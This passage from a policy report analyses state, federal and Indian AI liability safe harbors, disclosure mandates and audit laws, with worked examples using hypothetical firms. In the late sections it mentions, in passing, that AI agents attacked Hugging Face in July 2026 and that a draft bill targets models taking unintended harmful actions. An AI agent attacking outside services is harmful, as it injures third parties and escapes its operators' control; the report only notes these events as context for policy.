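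The act gave Pellbrook a rebuttable presumption that it had used reasonable care if it did what the act already required, such as telling employers about the software's limitations, training data and tests for bias. The presumption did not depend on any outside standard. The act mentioned model cards as one way to make these disclosures. If Pellbrook had skipped the documentation, it would have violated the act as well as lost the presumption.

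Employers had to run a risk management program that was reasonable in light of NIST's framework, ISO/IEC 42001 or an equivalent, although some with fewer than 50 employees were exempt. For most employers, then, the standards were already close to compulsory. Developers had no such duty, so the act's affirmative defense was their main legal reason to adopt a framework. To use it, Pellbrook would have had to prove that it:

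- discovered the violation through feedback it had encouraged, adversarial testing or internal review;
- cured the violation; and
- otherwise complied with both NIST's framework and ISO/IEC 42001, with an equivalent framework, or with one that the attorney general had designated.

If Pellbrook's testers had found that the software ranked women lower than equally qualified men, and Pellbrook had fixed it, the company would have had a complete defense against a claim by the attorney general. A rejected applicant could still have sued under ordinary discrimination law, where neither the presumption nor the defense applied. Still, this design was better than protecting any developer that publishes a model card, because a company could not qualify for protection with paperwork alone.

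### Why Colorado dropped the defenses

Governor Jared Polis signed the 2024 act but complained of its "complex compliance regime," according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026). Industry also objected, and legislators postponed the start date from February to June 30, 2026. In April 2026 the AI developer xAI sued to block the act. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, reports in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) that xAI made First Amendment and equal protection claims and that the US Justice Department moved to join the case. The attorney general agreed to hold off on enforcement. On May 14, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189, so no company could ever use the 2024 act's defenses.

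Colorado dropped the defenses because it dropped the duties they were tied to. The Colorado General Assembly's *The Use of Automated Decision-Making Technology in Consequential Decisions* (2026) contains no general duty of care and no requirement to run a risk program. Since the law doesn't require reasonable care, a court has no reason to presume that a company exercised it. The law mainly requires companies to supply documents and notices, and to let people correct their data and ask for human review. Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation* (2026) argues that losing the defenses matters less than it seems, because companies need them less when their obligations are clear.

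Shook, Hardy & Bacon's *Colorado Enacts Artificial Intelligence Law*, written when Polis signed the first act, had called the original provisions "strong safe harbors." That is compatible with the firm's later assessment, because a defense is most useful to a company that cannot tell in advance whether it has been careful enough, and much less useful to one that only has to check whether it sent a notice.

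Some people who wanted changes would have strengthened the safe harbor instead. One set of proposed edits, in a document from the Colorado General Assembly, would have replaced the rebuttable presumption with a rule that a compliant developer "shall be deemed" to have used reasonable care. The attorney general presumably could not have argued otherwise.

Complying with the new law, which is due to take effect on January 1, 2027, is no defense under any other law. But in suits under Colorado's discrimination laws, the new law requires courts to divide fault between developer and employer, and developers are not liable for uses they did not intend, document, market or contract for. If Pellbrook consistently sells its software for hiring warehouse workers and an employer uses it to choose managers, Pellbrook should owe nothing for the employer's misuse. This gives developers a legal reason to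 document intended uses carefully and narrowly, whether or not they test their software any better.

### Texas and section 552.105(e)

Texas's law took effect on January 1, 2026. Fryc describes it as giving an affirmative defense to companies that comply with NIST's framework. Ferraro and Saber (2025), in *Texas Just Created A New Model for State AI Regulation*, also list substantial compliance as a defense in its own right. The text is narrower. Under section 552.105(e) of the Texas Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Protection* (2025), a defendant is not liable if it discovers a violation through one of the following:

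- feedback from someone who believes a violation has occurred;
- testing, including red-team testing;
- following guidelines set by state agencies; or
- an internal review process, *if* the defendant substantially complies with NIST's generative AI profile (the 2024 supplement to its framework) or another recognized risk framework.

Following NIST's framework is a condition only for violations that a company finds through internal review. If its testers find the violation, the company is protected even if it has never read the framework. Following the framework does not protect a company under this list if it never discovers its violation.

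Unlike Colorado's defense, Texas's does not expressly require the company to fix the violations it finds. Read literally, it would let Pellbrook discover a violation in testing, carry on as before and owe nothing, though a court would probably resist that reading.

Texas also gives companies considerable protection without requiring anything in return. It presumes that every defendant used reasonable care, even though the chapter contains no general duty of care. The presumption may be left over from the much broader bill that legislators introduced in December 2024. The act also excuses a company when someone else uses its system in a prohibited way. Ball's plan would protect only certified developers from misuse claims, but its protection would apply to private lawsuits, which the Texas rule does not cover.

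The attorney general must also give a company 60 days to cure a violation before suing. A company that cures the violation in that time, explains the cure in writing and updates its policies avoids the penalty whether or not it follows a framework. Following a framework therefore helps mainly when a company can't cure a violation in time.

Most companies also have little liability to avoid under this law. Its main bans on private companies cover intentional misconduct, such as building a system to encourage suicide or to discriminate unlawfully. A difference in outcomes between groups is not enough to prove intent. Pellbrook would therefore need no defense under this law if its software ranked women lower by accident, and Larkfield would need none for an accidental overdose. A company that intended to break the law would rarely need an internal review to discover the violation, unless a few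 employees had acted without management's knowledge.

The penalty for an incurable violation is between $80,000 and $200,000. If Pellbrook had a 5% chance of one such violation a year, its expected penalty would be at most $10,000 a year. The framework would remove only the part of that risk that internal review caught. A standard that cost $3 million a year, like Larkfield's card, would have to save a company from 15 maximum penalties a year to pay for itself. Some companies have more at stake, because a continuing violation can cost up to $40,000 a day and state agencies can suspend the licenses of businesses they regulate.

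Texas's law may still encourage companies to adopt NIST's framework more strongly than its text justifies. Ferraro and Saber, both lawyers, advise companies to comply substantially with the framework or a similar one and to document their compliance. Clients who take that advice will adopt the framework even if the defense would rarely help them, much as Morse found that intermediaries treat safe harbors as requirements. The attorney general can also start an investigation after a single consumer complaint and demand a system's performance metrics and known limitations, which a company that already has a good model card could provide quickly.

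### Utah's filed policies

Utah's defense concerns chatbots that offer something like therapy. The Utah Legislature's *Artificial Intelligence Amendments* (2025) lets a supplier write a safety policy, file it with the state's consumer protection division and use it as an affirmative defense. The policy must state what the chatbot is for and what it can and can't do, then describe 15 kinds of procedure. They include:

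- involving licensed therapists in development and review;
- testing before release, and regularly afterward, to ensure that the chatbot is no riskier than therapy with a licensed therapist;
- responding in real time when someone is at acute risk of physical harm; and
- putting users' safety ahead of engagement and profit.

The supplier must also keep records of its foundation models, its training data and its efforts to make the chatbot accurate and safe. Together, the policy and records contain much of the same information as a model card and a set of evaluations, although the law doesn't require the supplier to publish them.

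These conditions address the likely harm much more directly than a general risk framework does. A chatbot company that took them seriously would have to consider what happens when a user mentions suicide. But the act does not require the division to approve the policy or check the tests, and it does not specify how to compare a chatbot's risk with a therapist's. The supplier also loses the defense if it was breaking any part of its own policy at the time of the alleged violation, so a cautious lawyer would advise it to promise as little as the 15 topics allow.

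Utah's mental health chatbot law, *Artificial Intelligence Applications Relating to Mental Health* (Utah Legislature, 2025), provides a defense based on a filed policy. The defense applies only to alleged violations of two subsections of the state's professional licensing code, which define unlawful and unprofessional conduct. The main risk under those subsections is an accusation of practicing therapy without a license. The defense does not cover violations of the chatbot law itself, although the National Law Review says it does. Those violations, such as selling users' health information, carry fines of up to $2,500 each. The defense would not help against a negligence suit by a user's family either.

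The defense could still be valuable to a company whose only product is a therapy chatbot, because losing a licensing case might end its business. It has no value for a general-purpose chatbot that nobody would mistake for a therapist.

Another Utah safe harbor protects companies whose generative AI clearly discloses at the start of a consumer interaction that it is AI (Future of Privacy Forum, *Overview of Utah's 2025 Enacted AI Legislation*, 2025). Most companies could qualify by adding a sentence to their chatbot's greeting, so high adoption would be weak evidence of the law's influence, as it was in Maine.

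### Montana's rule for critical infrastructure

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mostly limits the government's power to restrict computing. It also requires anyone who uses an AI system to control critical infrastructure, such as a power plant, to write a reasonable risk management policy, but only after the system is in use. The operator must consider NIST's framework, an ISO standard or another recognized framework when writing the policy, but could presumably reject most of the framework's recommendations.

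Montana's act specifies no penalty, names no enforcer, and offers no liability protection. It cites an ISO standard as "ISO/IEC 4200," evidently a misprint for 42001, and the error remains in the published code, the Montana Legislature's *Infrastructure Controlled by Critical Artificial Intelligence System* (2025). MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* reports that the original bill would also have required operators to be able to switch control back to humans, but legislators removed that requirement.

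The rule could still matter in a negligence suit over a blackout, where a missing policy might help to show carelessness.

### Disclosure in California and New York

California and New York require developers of the most capable models to make disclosures. SB 53, the California Legislature's *Artificial intelligence models* (2025), applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a safety framework that describes, among other things, their approach to incorporating national and international standards and industry best practices. A developer could probably meet this requirement by explaining that it uses none of them.

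A large developer must comply with the framework it publishes and may not make materially false or misleading statements about its compliance. If the framework says the developer follows ISO/IEC 42001, that voluntary standard becomes a legal obligation for the developer. The attorney general can seek civil penalties of up to $1 million, according to the bill tracker BillTrack50. This gives a cautious developer a reason to name fewer standards, which is the opposite of the incentive a safe harbor would create.

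SB 53 also makes part of a model card compulsory. Before releasing a new frontier model, every developer it covers must publish a report on matters such as the model's intended uses and restrictions, and large developers must add summaries of their catastrophic risk assessments. A model card containing this information meets the requirement. The legislature found that the major developers were already publishing safety frameworks voluntarily, but that not all of them were reporting consistently or in enough detail.

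New York's RAISE Act is similar and takes effect on January 1, 2027. Fryc notes that developers must disclose how they "handle" outside standards. Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains that companies that only build applications on other developers' models are exempt. According to the law firm Davis Polk, a state office may accept federal rules or guidance as an alternative standard for reporting incidents. A developer could then follow one set of reporting rules instead of two, but this would not protect it from lawsuits.

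### Enforcement and adoption in 2026

As of early December 2026, no company appears to have invoked the Texas or Utah defense in a reported case, and neither state seems to have published figures on how many companies have tried to qualify. The lack of Texas cases is hard to interpret because a company that cures its violation after receiving notice is not sued. Court records would therefore look much the same whether the law was working well or nobody was enforcing it.

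Lawsuits against AI developers, such as California's against OpenAI, rely on older law. The Texas attorney general settled with a health care AI company in 2024, before the state had an AI act, over allegedly misleading claims about the company's products. The Texas and Utah defenses would not apply to either case.

Colorado offers an unplanned test of whether companies keep following a standard after the law stops rewarding them for it. The law firm Shook, Hardy & Bacon thinks many businesses had probably already adopted procedures to prepare for the June 2026 start date and must now decide whether to keep them. A survey of those businesses would help show whether they wanted the risk programs apart from the legal benefit.

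Colorado will also publish some enforcement data. From January 2028, the attorney general must report each year how many actions the office has filed and how many chances to cure violations it has offered. The requirement expires at the start of 2030, so the law guarantees only two reports. They may not contain much, because the legislature budgeted $46,190 for the state's law department in the first year, assuming it would need less than half of one extra employee.

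Utah could provide the best measure of safe harbor adoption because every company that wants the chatbot defense has to file a policy. A researcher could compare the number of filings with the number of mental health chatbots available in the state. To learn whether users were any safer, the researcher would also need data on how the chatbots handled people in crisis. A company that qualifies for the defense must give users a way to report harmful conversations, but it doesn't have to send those reports to the state.

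## Legislative records of proposed AI safe harbors

Companies can use the defenses in Colorado, Texas and Utah only in cases brought by state officials. California's SB 813, the federal RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444 went further and would have protected AI companies from lawsuits by people their products injured. Only SB 813 has become law, and only after legislators removed that protection. The amendments, committee analyses and lobbyists' letters show what each side wanted and gave up. These records are poor evidence about safety, because many of the witnesses had a stake in the outcome and nobody had data on how liability protection would change companies' behavior.

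### SB 813's full defense

SB 813 started as a bill about how long occupational therapists must keep their clients' records. In March 2025 its author, State Senator Jerry McNerney, replaced the text with a plan for certifying AI that resembled Dean Ball's. He amended it repeatedly over the next 18 months, as the successive texts in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show.

| Version | Who would check AI systems | Effect in an injury lawsuit |
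|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Private certifiers designated by the attorney general | Affirmative defense, except for intentional misconduct |
| May 2025 | The same | Rebuttable presumption that the developer used reasonable care |
| January 2026 | Private verifiers designated by a state commission | None |
| July 2026 | Auditors applying the commission's standards | An audit is relevant evidence but not conclusive |
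| Signed September 2026 | Private verifiers designated by a state agency | The same |

In the March 2025 version, a certificate that was valid at the time of the injury defeated any claim for personal injury or property damage, unless the misconduct was intentional. This protection went well beyond Ball's plan, which covers only misuse by others and doesn't protect reckless developers. If Larkfield's prescription model had been certified, the kidney patient would have lost even after proving that Larkfield was reckless.

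The California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025) gives the example of a developer that gets its driverless-car software certified and sells it to a fleet owner. The fleet owner notices serious safety problems but puts the cars on public streets anyway, and one of them kills a pedestrian. The pedestrian's family could not have held either company liable, because the bill's defense was available to anyone sued over a certified system. The fleet owner would also have had a reason not to look for problems, since nobody could then have shown that the owner meant any harm.

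A defense this strong would have been worth close to $6 million a year on the earlier figures for Larkfield, twice the cost of the card. The committee's staff warned of a "check-the-box" approach to safety, in which certified companies would have little financial reason to do more than the minimum. They also expected certifiers to compete for clients by lowering their standards. The attorney general could have revoked a certifier's designation but not modified its plan, and certifiers would have audited their own independence. Fathom, the organization that sponsored the bill, hoped to become a certifier and thought only a handful of organizations could qualify.

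McNerney argued that independent experts could adapt standards as the technology changes without imposing excessive bureaucracy on developers. A group of academics and civil society experts agreed, writing that traditional agencies struggle to regulate AI because its capabilities are so hard to forecast. These are decent arguments for having outside experts write the standards, but they don't explain why an injured person should lose her claim.

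The Consumer Attorneys of California, who represent injured people, called the defense unjustified. They argued that a company could already tell a court that meeting a certifier's standard was reasonable care if the standard was good, and that meeting an inadequate standard should not excuse the company. This is a fair description of how negligence cases work, as the tugboat decision shows, but it does not explain why a developer would pay for outside certification if a jury is free to ignore the result.

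A coalition of technology and children's groups preferred simply to require AI companies to submit to regulation. It described a hypothetical case in which an armed drone accidentally shoots down an airliner and the drone's certified developer owes the victims nothing.

Business groups opposed the bill too, although it offered their members nearly complete protection. The California Chamber of Commerce complained that terms like "heightened care" were vague and that the attorney general's office lacked technical expertise. TechNet, a technology trade association, wanted California to rely on established standards bodies instead. Both objected to keeping industry out of the certifying organizations. They may have expected certification to become unavoidable in practice, under standards their members had not written.

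### How the shield disappeared

At the April 2025 hearing, McNerney agreed to replace the defense with a presumption that a certified developer had used reasonable care. The presumption did not cover companies that only used the software, such as the fleet owner. A plaintiff could overcome the presumption by introducing admissible evidence that the court found contrary to it, according to the California Senate Committee on Appropriations' *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025).

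This was a much larger concession than it sounds, because the patient needs an expert witness anyway, and that witness could also overcome such a presumption. The Appropriations Committee's staff even thought the presumption might encourage people to file lawsuits they otherwise would not have, but did not explain why.

By January 2026 McNerney had removed the presumption as well. The California Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 813* (2026) records TechNet's complaint that the bill now "lacks clear incentives." This is a reasonable objection to a voluntary scheme, but an odd one from TechNet, which had opposed the bill when it offered a very strong incentive.

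Fathom compared its plan to LEED, a voluntary rating system for green buildings that spread without a liability shield because tenants and government agencies ask for it. The Judiciary Committee's staff had suggested in 2025 that customers' trust might be enough of a reward for certification. It is uncertain whether hospitals would pay more for a certified prescription model, and neither Fathom nor the committee offered evidence.

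The California Senate passed SB 813 by a vote of 31–7. By July, the consumer lawyers were no longer listed as opponents, and the remaining opponents all represented business, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026). Several AI safety groups supported the bill or offered to support it if McNerney amended it.

At that stage, a seven-member state commission was to publish a minimum standard for complying with state law and an advanced standard for companies that wanted to exceed it. The Chamber of Commerce asked whether these would be advice or "de facto regulatory benchmarks," adopted without the public procedures that California requires for regulations. It also doubted that seven people could know enough to write standards for health care, finance and transportation. In August, McNerney removed the commission and the state's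 job of writing standards.

### What the signed law does in court

Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 813 on September 9, 2026. It takes effect on January 1, 2027, and gives a state agency until the start of 2028 to set the criteria for independent verification organizations (IVOs), the private bodies that will assess AI systems. Companies don't have to hire an IVO. IVOs can charge the companies they assess, so they may worry about losing clients even though their fees can't depend on the result.

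A companion law, AB 1405, creates a registry of AI auditors by 2029, as reported in Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026).

The Assembly committee's July amendments added the signed text's only sentence on private lawsuits. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, the fact that an audit was performed under a standard identified through the law is "relevant to, but not conclusive of, the action." The audit therefore counts only as evidence, which is the weakest legal effect it could have. The consumer lawyers had said courts could already do nearly the same thing.

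The sentence refers to any audit that was performed, whether or not the company passed it. If Larkfield's auditor had found the model unreliable on kidney patients, the patient's lawyer could presumably use the audit too. A developer that expects bad results therefore has a reason not to order an audit.

In its letter *SB 813 (McNerney) California Artificial Intelligence Standards and Safety Commission* (2026), the Business Software Alliance, a software trade association, warned that the sentence could make voluntary audits "a de facto expectation." It asked the legislature to specify that a missing audit could not by itself establish negligence. The signed law is narrower and provides only that it does not create liability *solely* for failing to comply with a standard.

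A patient's lawyer can therefore still argue that a careful developer would have hired an auditor, much as Judge Hand reasoned about radios on tugs. But lawyers could make that argument without SB 813, so the sentence probably adds little pressure on developers to hire one. It might add more if corporate lawyers read it as a hint to buy an audit, as one would expect from Morse's work on intermediaries.

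The trade association had a stronger case when it complained that the law doesn't make clear which standards count. The August amendments removed the state's own standards but left the reference to "identified" ones. The law gives working groups a role in identifying standards but doesn't specify who makes the final choice, so a judge may have to decide that in the first case.

The software industry was not united. OpenAI belongs to the Business Software Alliance but supported both California laws.

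### Two bills that traded disclosure for immunity

The RISE Act and Illinois's SB 3444, the *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act*, each offered immunity to developers that published documents about their models.

| | RISE Act (federal, June 2025) | SB 3444 (Illinois, 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Harm covered | Errors when a licensed professional uses the product for a client | At least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in property damage, from certain weapons or from a model acting on its own |
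| Documents to publish | Model card and model specification | Safety protocol and a summary of test results |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets unrelated to safety, each with a written reason | Anything necessary to protect security, trade secrets or proprietary information |
| Conduct not protected | Recklessness or willful misconduct | Recklessness or intent |
| Condition after release | Update the documents within 30 days of a new version or a newly found material failure | None |

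Senator Cynthia Lummis, the RISE Act's sponsor, denied in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that the bill offered "blanket immunity." She argued that doctors and lawyers would remain responsible for their advice and that the bill's disclosures would help them choose and supervise their tools. She also blamed differing state liability rules for discouraging investment.

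To qualify for immunity under the U.S. Senate bill, a developer must disclose a model specification, which includes the hidden instructions a product receives before a user types anything and the guidance given to people who rate its answers during training. The developer must also provide a model card at least as rigorous as those of "industry peers." If competitors of a medical AI company began reporting dosing errors by type of patient, the company would have to do so too or risk losing its immunity. But if they all published model cards with little detail, the company could do the same and keep its immunity. This departs from *The T.J. Hooper*, which held that a company can be negligent even when it follows common industry practice.

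The bill does not require a developer to fix the flaws it discloses. Suppose Larkfield's model makes a subtle dosing error that a careful doctor could easily miss. The patient can't recover damages from the doctor, who was not negligent, so Lummis's argument that professionals stay responsible doesn't help her. She can recover from Larkfield only if it was reckless.

The 30-day rule leaves a similar gap. If Larkfield discovered the error on June 1 and the patient was hurt on June 20, Larkfield would still be within its deadline for updating the card and would probably keep its immunity unless a court considered the delay reckless.

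The bill went to the Senate Commerce Committee, but Congress did not pass it by December 1, 2025, when it was supposed to take effect.

SB 3444 applied to far larger disasters. It covered developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations or more than $100 million of computing. If someone used such a model in a chemical weapon attack that killed 110 people, its developer could have been immune, but the developer would have faced ordinary liability if the attack had killed 90. Ball had considered the opposite arrangement, a shield that covers small incidents and weakens or disappears above a threshold.

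Protecting developers from the largest claims is hard to defend because, as Shavell showed, these claims already deter them least. SB 3444 would have removed much of the remaining incentive to prevent such harms, and it provided no fund for victims.

The conditions would also have required very little new safety work. The protocol needed only a "high-level summary" of topics such as testing and security. A developer had to follow it before releasing the model but could keep the shield without following it afterward. California's SB 53 already required large developers to publish similar documents. A developer with a similar protocol could also qualify by accepting the safety requirements adopted under Article 56 of the EU's AI Act, presumably the Code of Practice that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Microsoft had already signed. In the adoption formula, *c* was close to zero for these companies,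 so nearly all of them would have taken the shield with almost no change to their practices.

### OpenAI's move to SB 315

SB 3444 was an OpenAI initiative, according to *Illinois Senate subcommittee holds hearing on legislation to regulate AI* (Cutinello, 2026). An OpenAI spokesperson said the company supported the bill's approach because it reduced the risk of serious harm while letting people and businesses use the technology.

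Anthropic called the bill a "get-out-of-jail-free card" (Munis, 2026, *Illinois is OpenAI and Anthropic's latest battleground*). Gabriel Weil, a law professor who has helped draft bills that would increase developers' liability, said it offered near-total protection in exchange for meeting a very weak requirement. Another law professor, Anat Lior, pointed out that companies engaged in highly dangerous activities are typically liable whatever their state of mind, so a test of intent or recklessness was a very low standard.

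The Secure AI Project, an advocacy group, said 90% of people it polled in Illinois opposed exempting AI companies from liability (Capitol Fax's *It's just a bill* (2026)). This is good evidence that the idea was unpopular, but people asked about exempting companies aren't told what the companies would do in return.

In May 2026 OpenAI reversed course. Its representative Caitlin Niedermeyer told the Illinois Senate, "We do not support the liability safe harbor included in SB 3444" (Miller 2026, *It's just a bill*). She said that OpenAI had backed the bill as a step toward consistent national rules, and that some people had mistaken its silence on the safe harbor for support.

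The explanation is hard to reconcile with the bill's text. SB 3444 required developers to publish only if they wanted the shield, so without the shield almost nothing would have been left to support. A simpler explanation is that OpenAI asked for more than it expected to get and dropped the request when it became embarrassing. The Senate sent SB 3444 back to its Assignments Committee on May 22, according to the Illinois General Assembly's *SB3444*, and the bill has apparently gone no further.

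OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed SB 315 instead. The House passed it unanimously, and Governor JB Pritzker signed it on July 6 (Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems*, 2026). Developers that build the most capable models and have more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks. From January 1, 2028, they must also hire an independent auditor every year, which neither California nor New York requires (Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law*, 2026).

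The auditor gets access to the materials it needs and reports on whether the developer has substantially complied, where it fell short and how good its internal controls are. The developer must publish a summary. This is a stronger check than the reports developers write themselves under SB 3444, but it still mainly tests compliance, so a developer could pass by writing an undemanding framework and following it.

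SB 315 doesn't give injured people a new right to sue, according to the Legal Examiner's *Illinois's New AI Law Won't Let You Sue Over AI Harm*. They would have to rely on existing law, such as negligence.

OpenAI accepted a compulsory audit weeks after asking for immunity. A mandate has one advantage for a large developer, since its largest rivals have to pay for audits too. OpenAI also said it wanted state laws to shape a national framework, and supporting a bill that was likely to pass gave it more influence over that framework than defending one that was likely to fail.

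### Bills that would increase liability

Other Illinois bills would have made AI companies easier to sue. HB 5044 would treat chatbots as products and hold their providers strictly liable for harm, a proposal that EPIC (2026) supported in testimony. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Product Liability Act* would allow claims over defective designs, inadequate warnings and broken express warranties. A company that substantially changed someone else's system would be liable as if it were the developer.

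SB 2502 would also define AI as a product. The Software and Information Industry Association objected that AI keeps changing in response to what people type, and that liability for the ideas it produces would violate the First Amendment. The First Amendment objection is more plausible for a chatbot's political opinions than for Larkfield's dosage instructions.

These bills don't reward developers for following a standard, but they would affect how well a safe harbor works. If Larkfield's patient no longer had to prove carelessness, *q*₀ would rise, and so would the amount Larkfield would pay for protection. A legislature that wants to use a safe harbor to get developers to adopt a demanding standard might therefore have to expand liability first. SB 3444's supporters offered a safe harbor without expanding liability.

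### Federal drafts in 2026

In June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte (R) and Lori Trahan (D) released a draft of the Great American AI Act. Its idea of independent verification organizations comes from the same debate as SB 813, but the draft would require large frontier developers to hire one twice a year. According to the California Assembly committee's analysis, these organizations would verify compliance and also judge whether a developer's safety framework and precautions were adequate. The judgment of adequacy makes the draft more demanding than Illinois's law.

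A federal center would license the organizations, review their findings, refer violations to the Attorney General and publish voluntary standards. This design is closer to Hadfield and Clark's regulatory markets than to Ball's plan.

By early December, members of Congress had put forward three major proposals for regulating the most capable models (Transformer, *The strongest AI bills yet*, 2026). Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act, Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act and a draft called the SAFE AI Act would each set up a regulator and let the government block dangerous models. The SAFE AI Act would also make developers liable when their models take unintended actions that harm outsiders, which could cover an incident like July's attack on Hugging Face. This rule would increase background liability, whereas SB 3444 would have reduced it.

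### From shields to mandates

For the largest developers, the record shows a shift from liability protection to mandates. SB 813 lost its liability defense, the RISE Act and SB 3444 stalled, and Illinois made outside audits compulsory. OpenAI changed sides within a few weeks. SB 813 originally offered developers legal protection if they chose independent verification, while a later proposal in Congress would require them to pay for it.

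*Newsom signs legislation establishing framework for third party AI auditors* (Fox-Sowell, 2026) reports that Newsom linked California's new laws to concerns about "recent incidents." Those incidents may have helped the mandates, but they can't explain why the liability shields failed. SB 813 had lost its last legal protection by January, and OpenAI disowned the shield in SB 3444 in May, two months before OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. More likely, the shields failed because they were unpopular, consumer lawyers fought them, and business groups didn't fight for them.

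The shift from voluntary to mandatory standards is much less clear for everyone else. California replaced SB 813's liability shield with a voluntary scheme. Illinois's law would not require a medium-sized company like Larkfield, with revenue well below $500 million, to hire an auditor. Legislators have also weakened mandates by removing the annual outside audits required by an early version of SB 53 and the original version of New York's RAISE Act.

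Lawmakers could also revive the liability shield by adding it to an audit mandate. Developers that already have to pay for audits would welcome protection for passing them, and Congress might offer it to win votes for a federal law. The shield would not increase adoption, because the audits would already be compulsory. It would only reduce what developers pay when a system that passed its audit still hurts someone.

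Illinois's compulsory audits begin on January 1, 2028, which is also California's deadline for setting its criteria for voluntary verification. The largest developers will be hiring auditors for Illinois anyway, so their participation in California's scheme would reveal little about its appeal. Participation by smaller developers would be more informative. If many of them pay for verification whose only legal benefit is evidence they can use in court, customers' trust may be a stronger incentive than the sponsors of these liability shields assumed.

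## Content provenance rules tied to legal protection

American legislators have mostly given up on offering immunity to companies that follow AI standards, but India has a rule of that kind in force. Websites there are generally immune from liability for what their users post, but since February 2026 they have risked losing that immunity if they don't label realistic AI-generated pictures, video and audio. California, the EU and China directly require companies to mark such media. All four sets of rules concern the same kind of standard, so they offer an unusually good chance to compare conditional immunity with mandates.

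### C2PA on one photograph

Suppose a news photographer takes a picture with a camera that supports C2PA. The camera computes a hash, a short code that would change if anyone altered the picture. It puts the hash in a record with the time and the camera model, and signs the record with a secret key. When she crops the picture, her editing program adds a second signed record that describes the crop, contains a new hash and points back to the first record.

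A reader can check the picture with software that recomputes the hash and tests the signatures. If someone had pasted a shark into the street and kept the old records, the hash would not match. A valid record shows who vouched for the file and that nobody has changed it since. But the photographer could have pointed her camera at an AI image on a screen, so the record does not prove that the street was flooded.

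TechInformed's *California AI Transparency Act becomes operative* points out that C2PA makes tampering evident but can't stop anyone from deleting the record. Platforms' upload software often deletes it along with all the file's other metadata, according to SoftwareSeni's *Durable Content Credentials*. The flood picture then looks like billions of others that never had a record, so the missing record doesn't prove anything about where the picture came from.

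An invisible watermark is a faint pattern in the image itself that can survive when the metadata is lost. C2PA can use the watermark to find a copy of the lost metadata stored elsewhere. On its own, an image generator's watermark is good evidence that the generator made or altered the image, but a determined person may be able to damage it.

A visible label is the only provenance signal most viewers will notice. It shows that a platform or an uploader believed the picture was synthetic, and anyone can crop it out. Tech Policy Press' *AI Disclosure Labels Risk Becoming Digital Background Noise* argues that a label helps only if people notice it and draw the right conclusion. People can easily make the mistake of assuming that a picture without a label is real.

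### India's conditions for immunity

Section 79 of India's Information Technology Act protects "intermediaries," which receive, store or transmit material for other people, from liability if they exercise due diligence as defined in the government's IT Rules. Ministers told the Rajya Sabha (2024), the upper house of Parliament, that a platform that breaks these rules loses its protection and can face prosecution under other laws. As with section 512 in the United States, the strength of this threat depends on how much liability the platform would face without the protection.

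The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) amended the rules on February 10, 2026, and gave platforms ten days to comply. The amendments cover audio, images and video that a computer has made or altered so that people are likely to mistake them for a real person or event. They leave out AI-written text, according to Freshfields' *India targets deepfakes and AI-generated content*. SCC Online's *IT Rules 2026 AI and intermediary compliance* (2026) lists three exceptions:

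- routine, good-faith editing, such as color correction or compression, that does not distort the meaning;
- good-faith documents, slides, training materials and research, including hypothetical illustrations, unless the result is a false document; and
- changes made only to improve accessibility, translation or searchability, without altering any material part of the original.

Suppose Tarnside, the video site from the DMCA example, offers Indian users an AI video maker. Tarnside must use reasonable technical measures to block unlawful results, such as sexual images of people who did not consent, forged documents and deceptive impersonations. It must put a prominent label on all other realistic AI videos and, where technically feasible, embed permanent metadata with a unique identifier. It can't let users remove the label or metadata.

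If Tarnside is large enough to count as a "significant social media intermediary," it must also ask each uploader whether a video is synthetic, check the answer by technical means and add any required label before publication. If it knowingly permits, promotes or fails to act on synthetic video that breaks the rules, the law treats Tarnside as having failed to exercise due diligence.

The amendments also shortened the deadlines for responding to orders and complaints, which MeitY's *IT Act & Rules*, a set of answers to common questions, summarizes:

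| What the platform receives | Old deadline | New deadline |
|---|---|---|
| A court order or a reasoned notice from a senior official | 36 hours | 3 hours |
| A complaint about nudity, sexual content or impersonation | 24 hours | 2 hours |
| Certain other requests to remove material | 72 hours | 36 hours |
| A general complaint | 15 days | 7 days |

The three-hour limit applies to unlawful material of any kind, whether or not AI produced it.

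### Gaps in the Indian rule

The duties don't specify a technical standard, so Tarnside could use its own metadata instead of C2PA. The ministry's examples of forbidden features are "remove watermark" and "export without metadata" options, which are features of editing tools. It is less clear whether a social media site risks its immunity when its upload software discards another company's C2PA record, which is the most common way these records are lost.

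The ministry's answers also leave it unclear whether Tarnside would lose its protection for a single unlabeled video or for everything it hosts. In the adoption formula, *L* would cover either one lawsuit or all the lawsuits anyone could bring over millions of videos. A cautious platform would plan for the second reading, so the uncertainty probably adds to the pressure.

The rule may not reach some companies that make AI images. The law firm AZB & Partners (2025), writing about an earlier draft, asked which companies fit the definition of an intermediary. According to ANI's *AI Safe Harbour Rules* (2026), the government told Parliament in July 2026 that whether a generative AI service fits depends on what the service does. A company whose model produces a picture on request is arguably creating material rather than carrying it for someone else. If courts agree, that company never had section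 79's immunity, so the threat of losing it would have no effect.

### Enforcement and binding advisories

The government has built tools for enforcement. IANS's *India Tightens Deepfake Rules* (2026) describes two systems for detecting deepfakes, called Saakshya and AI Vishleshak, and a central portal, SAHYOG, for sending removal notices to platforms. But no platform appears to have lost its immunity over a missing label. Platforms may be complying, or officials may care more about removing material than about labels.

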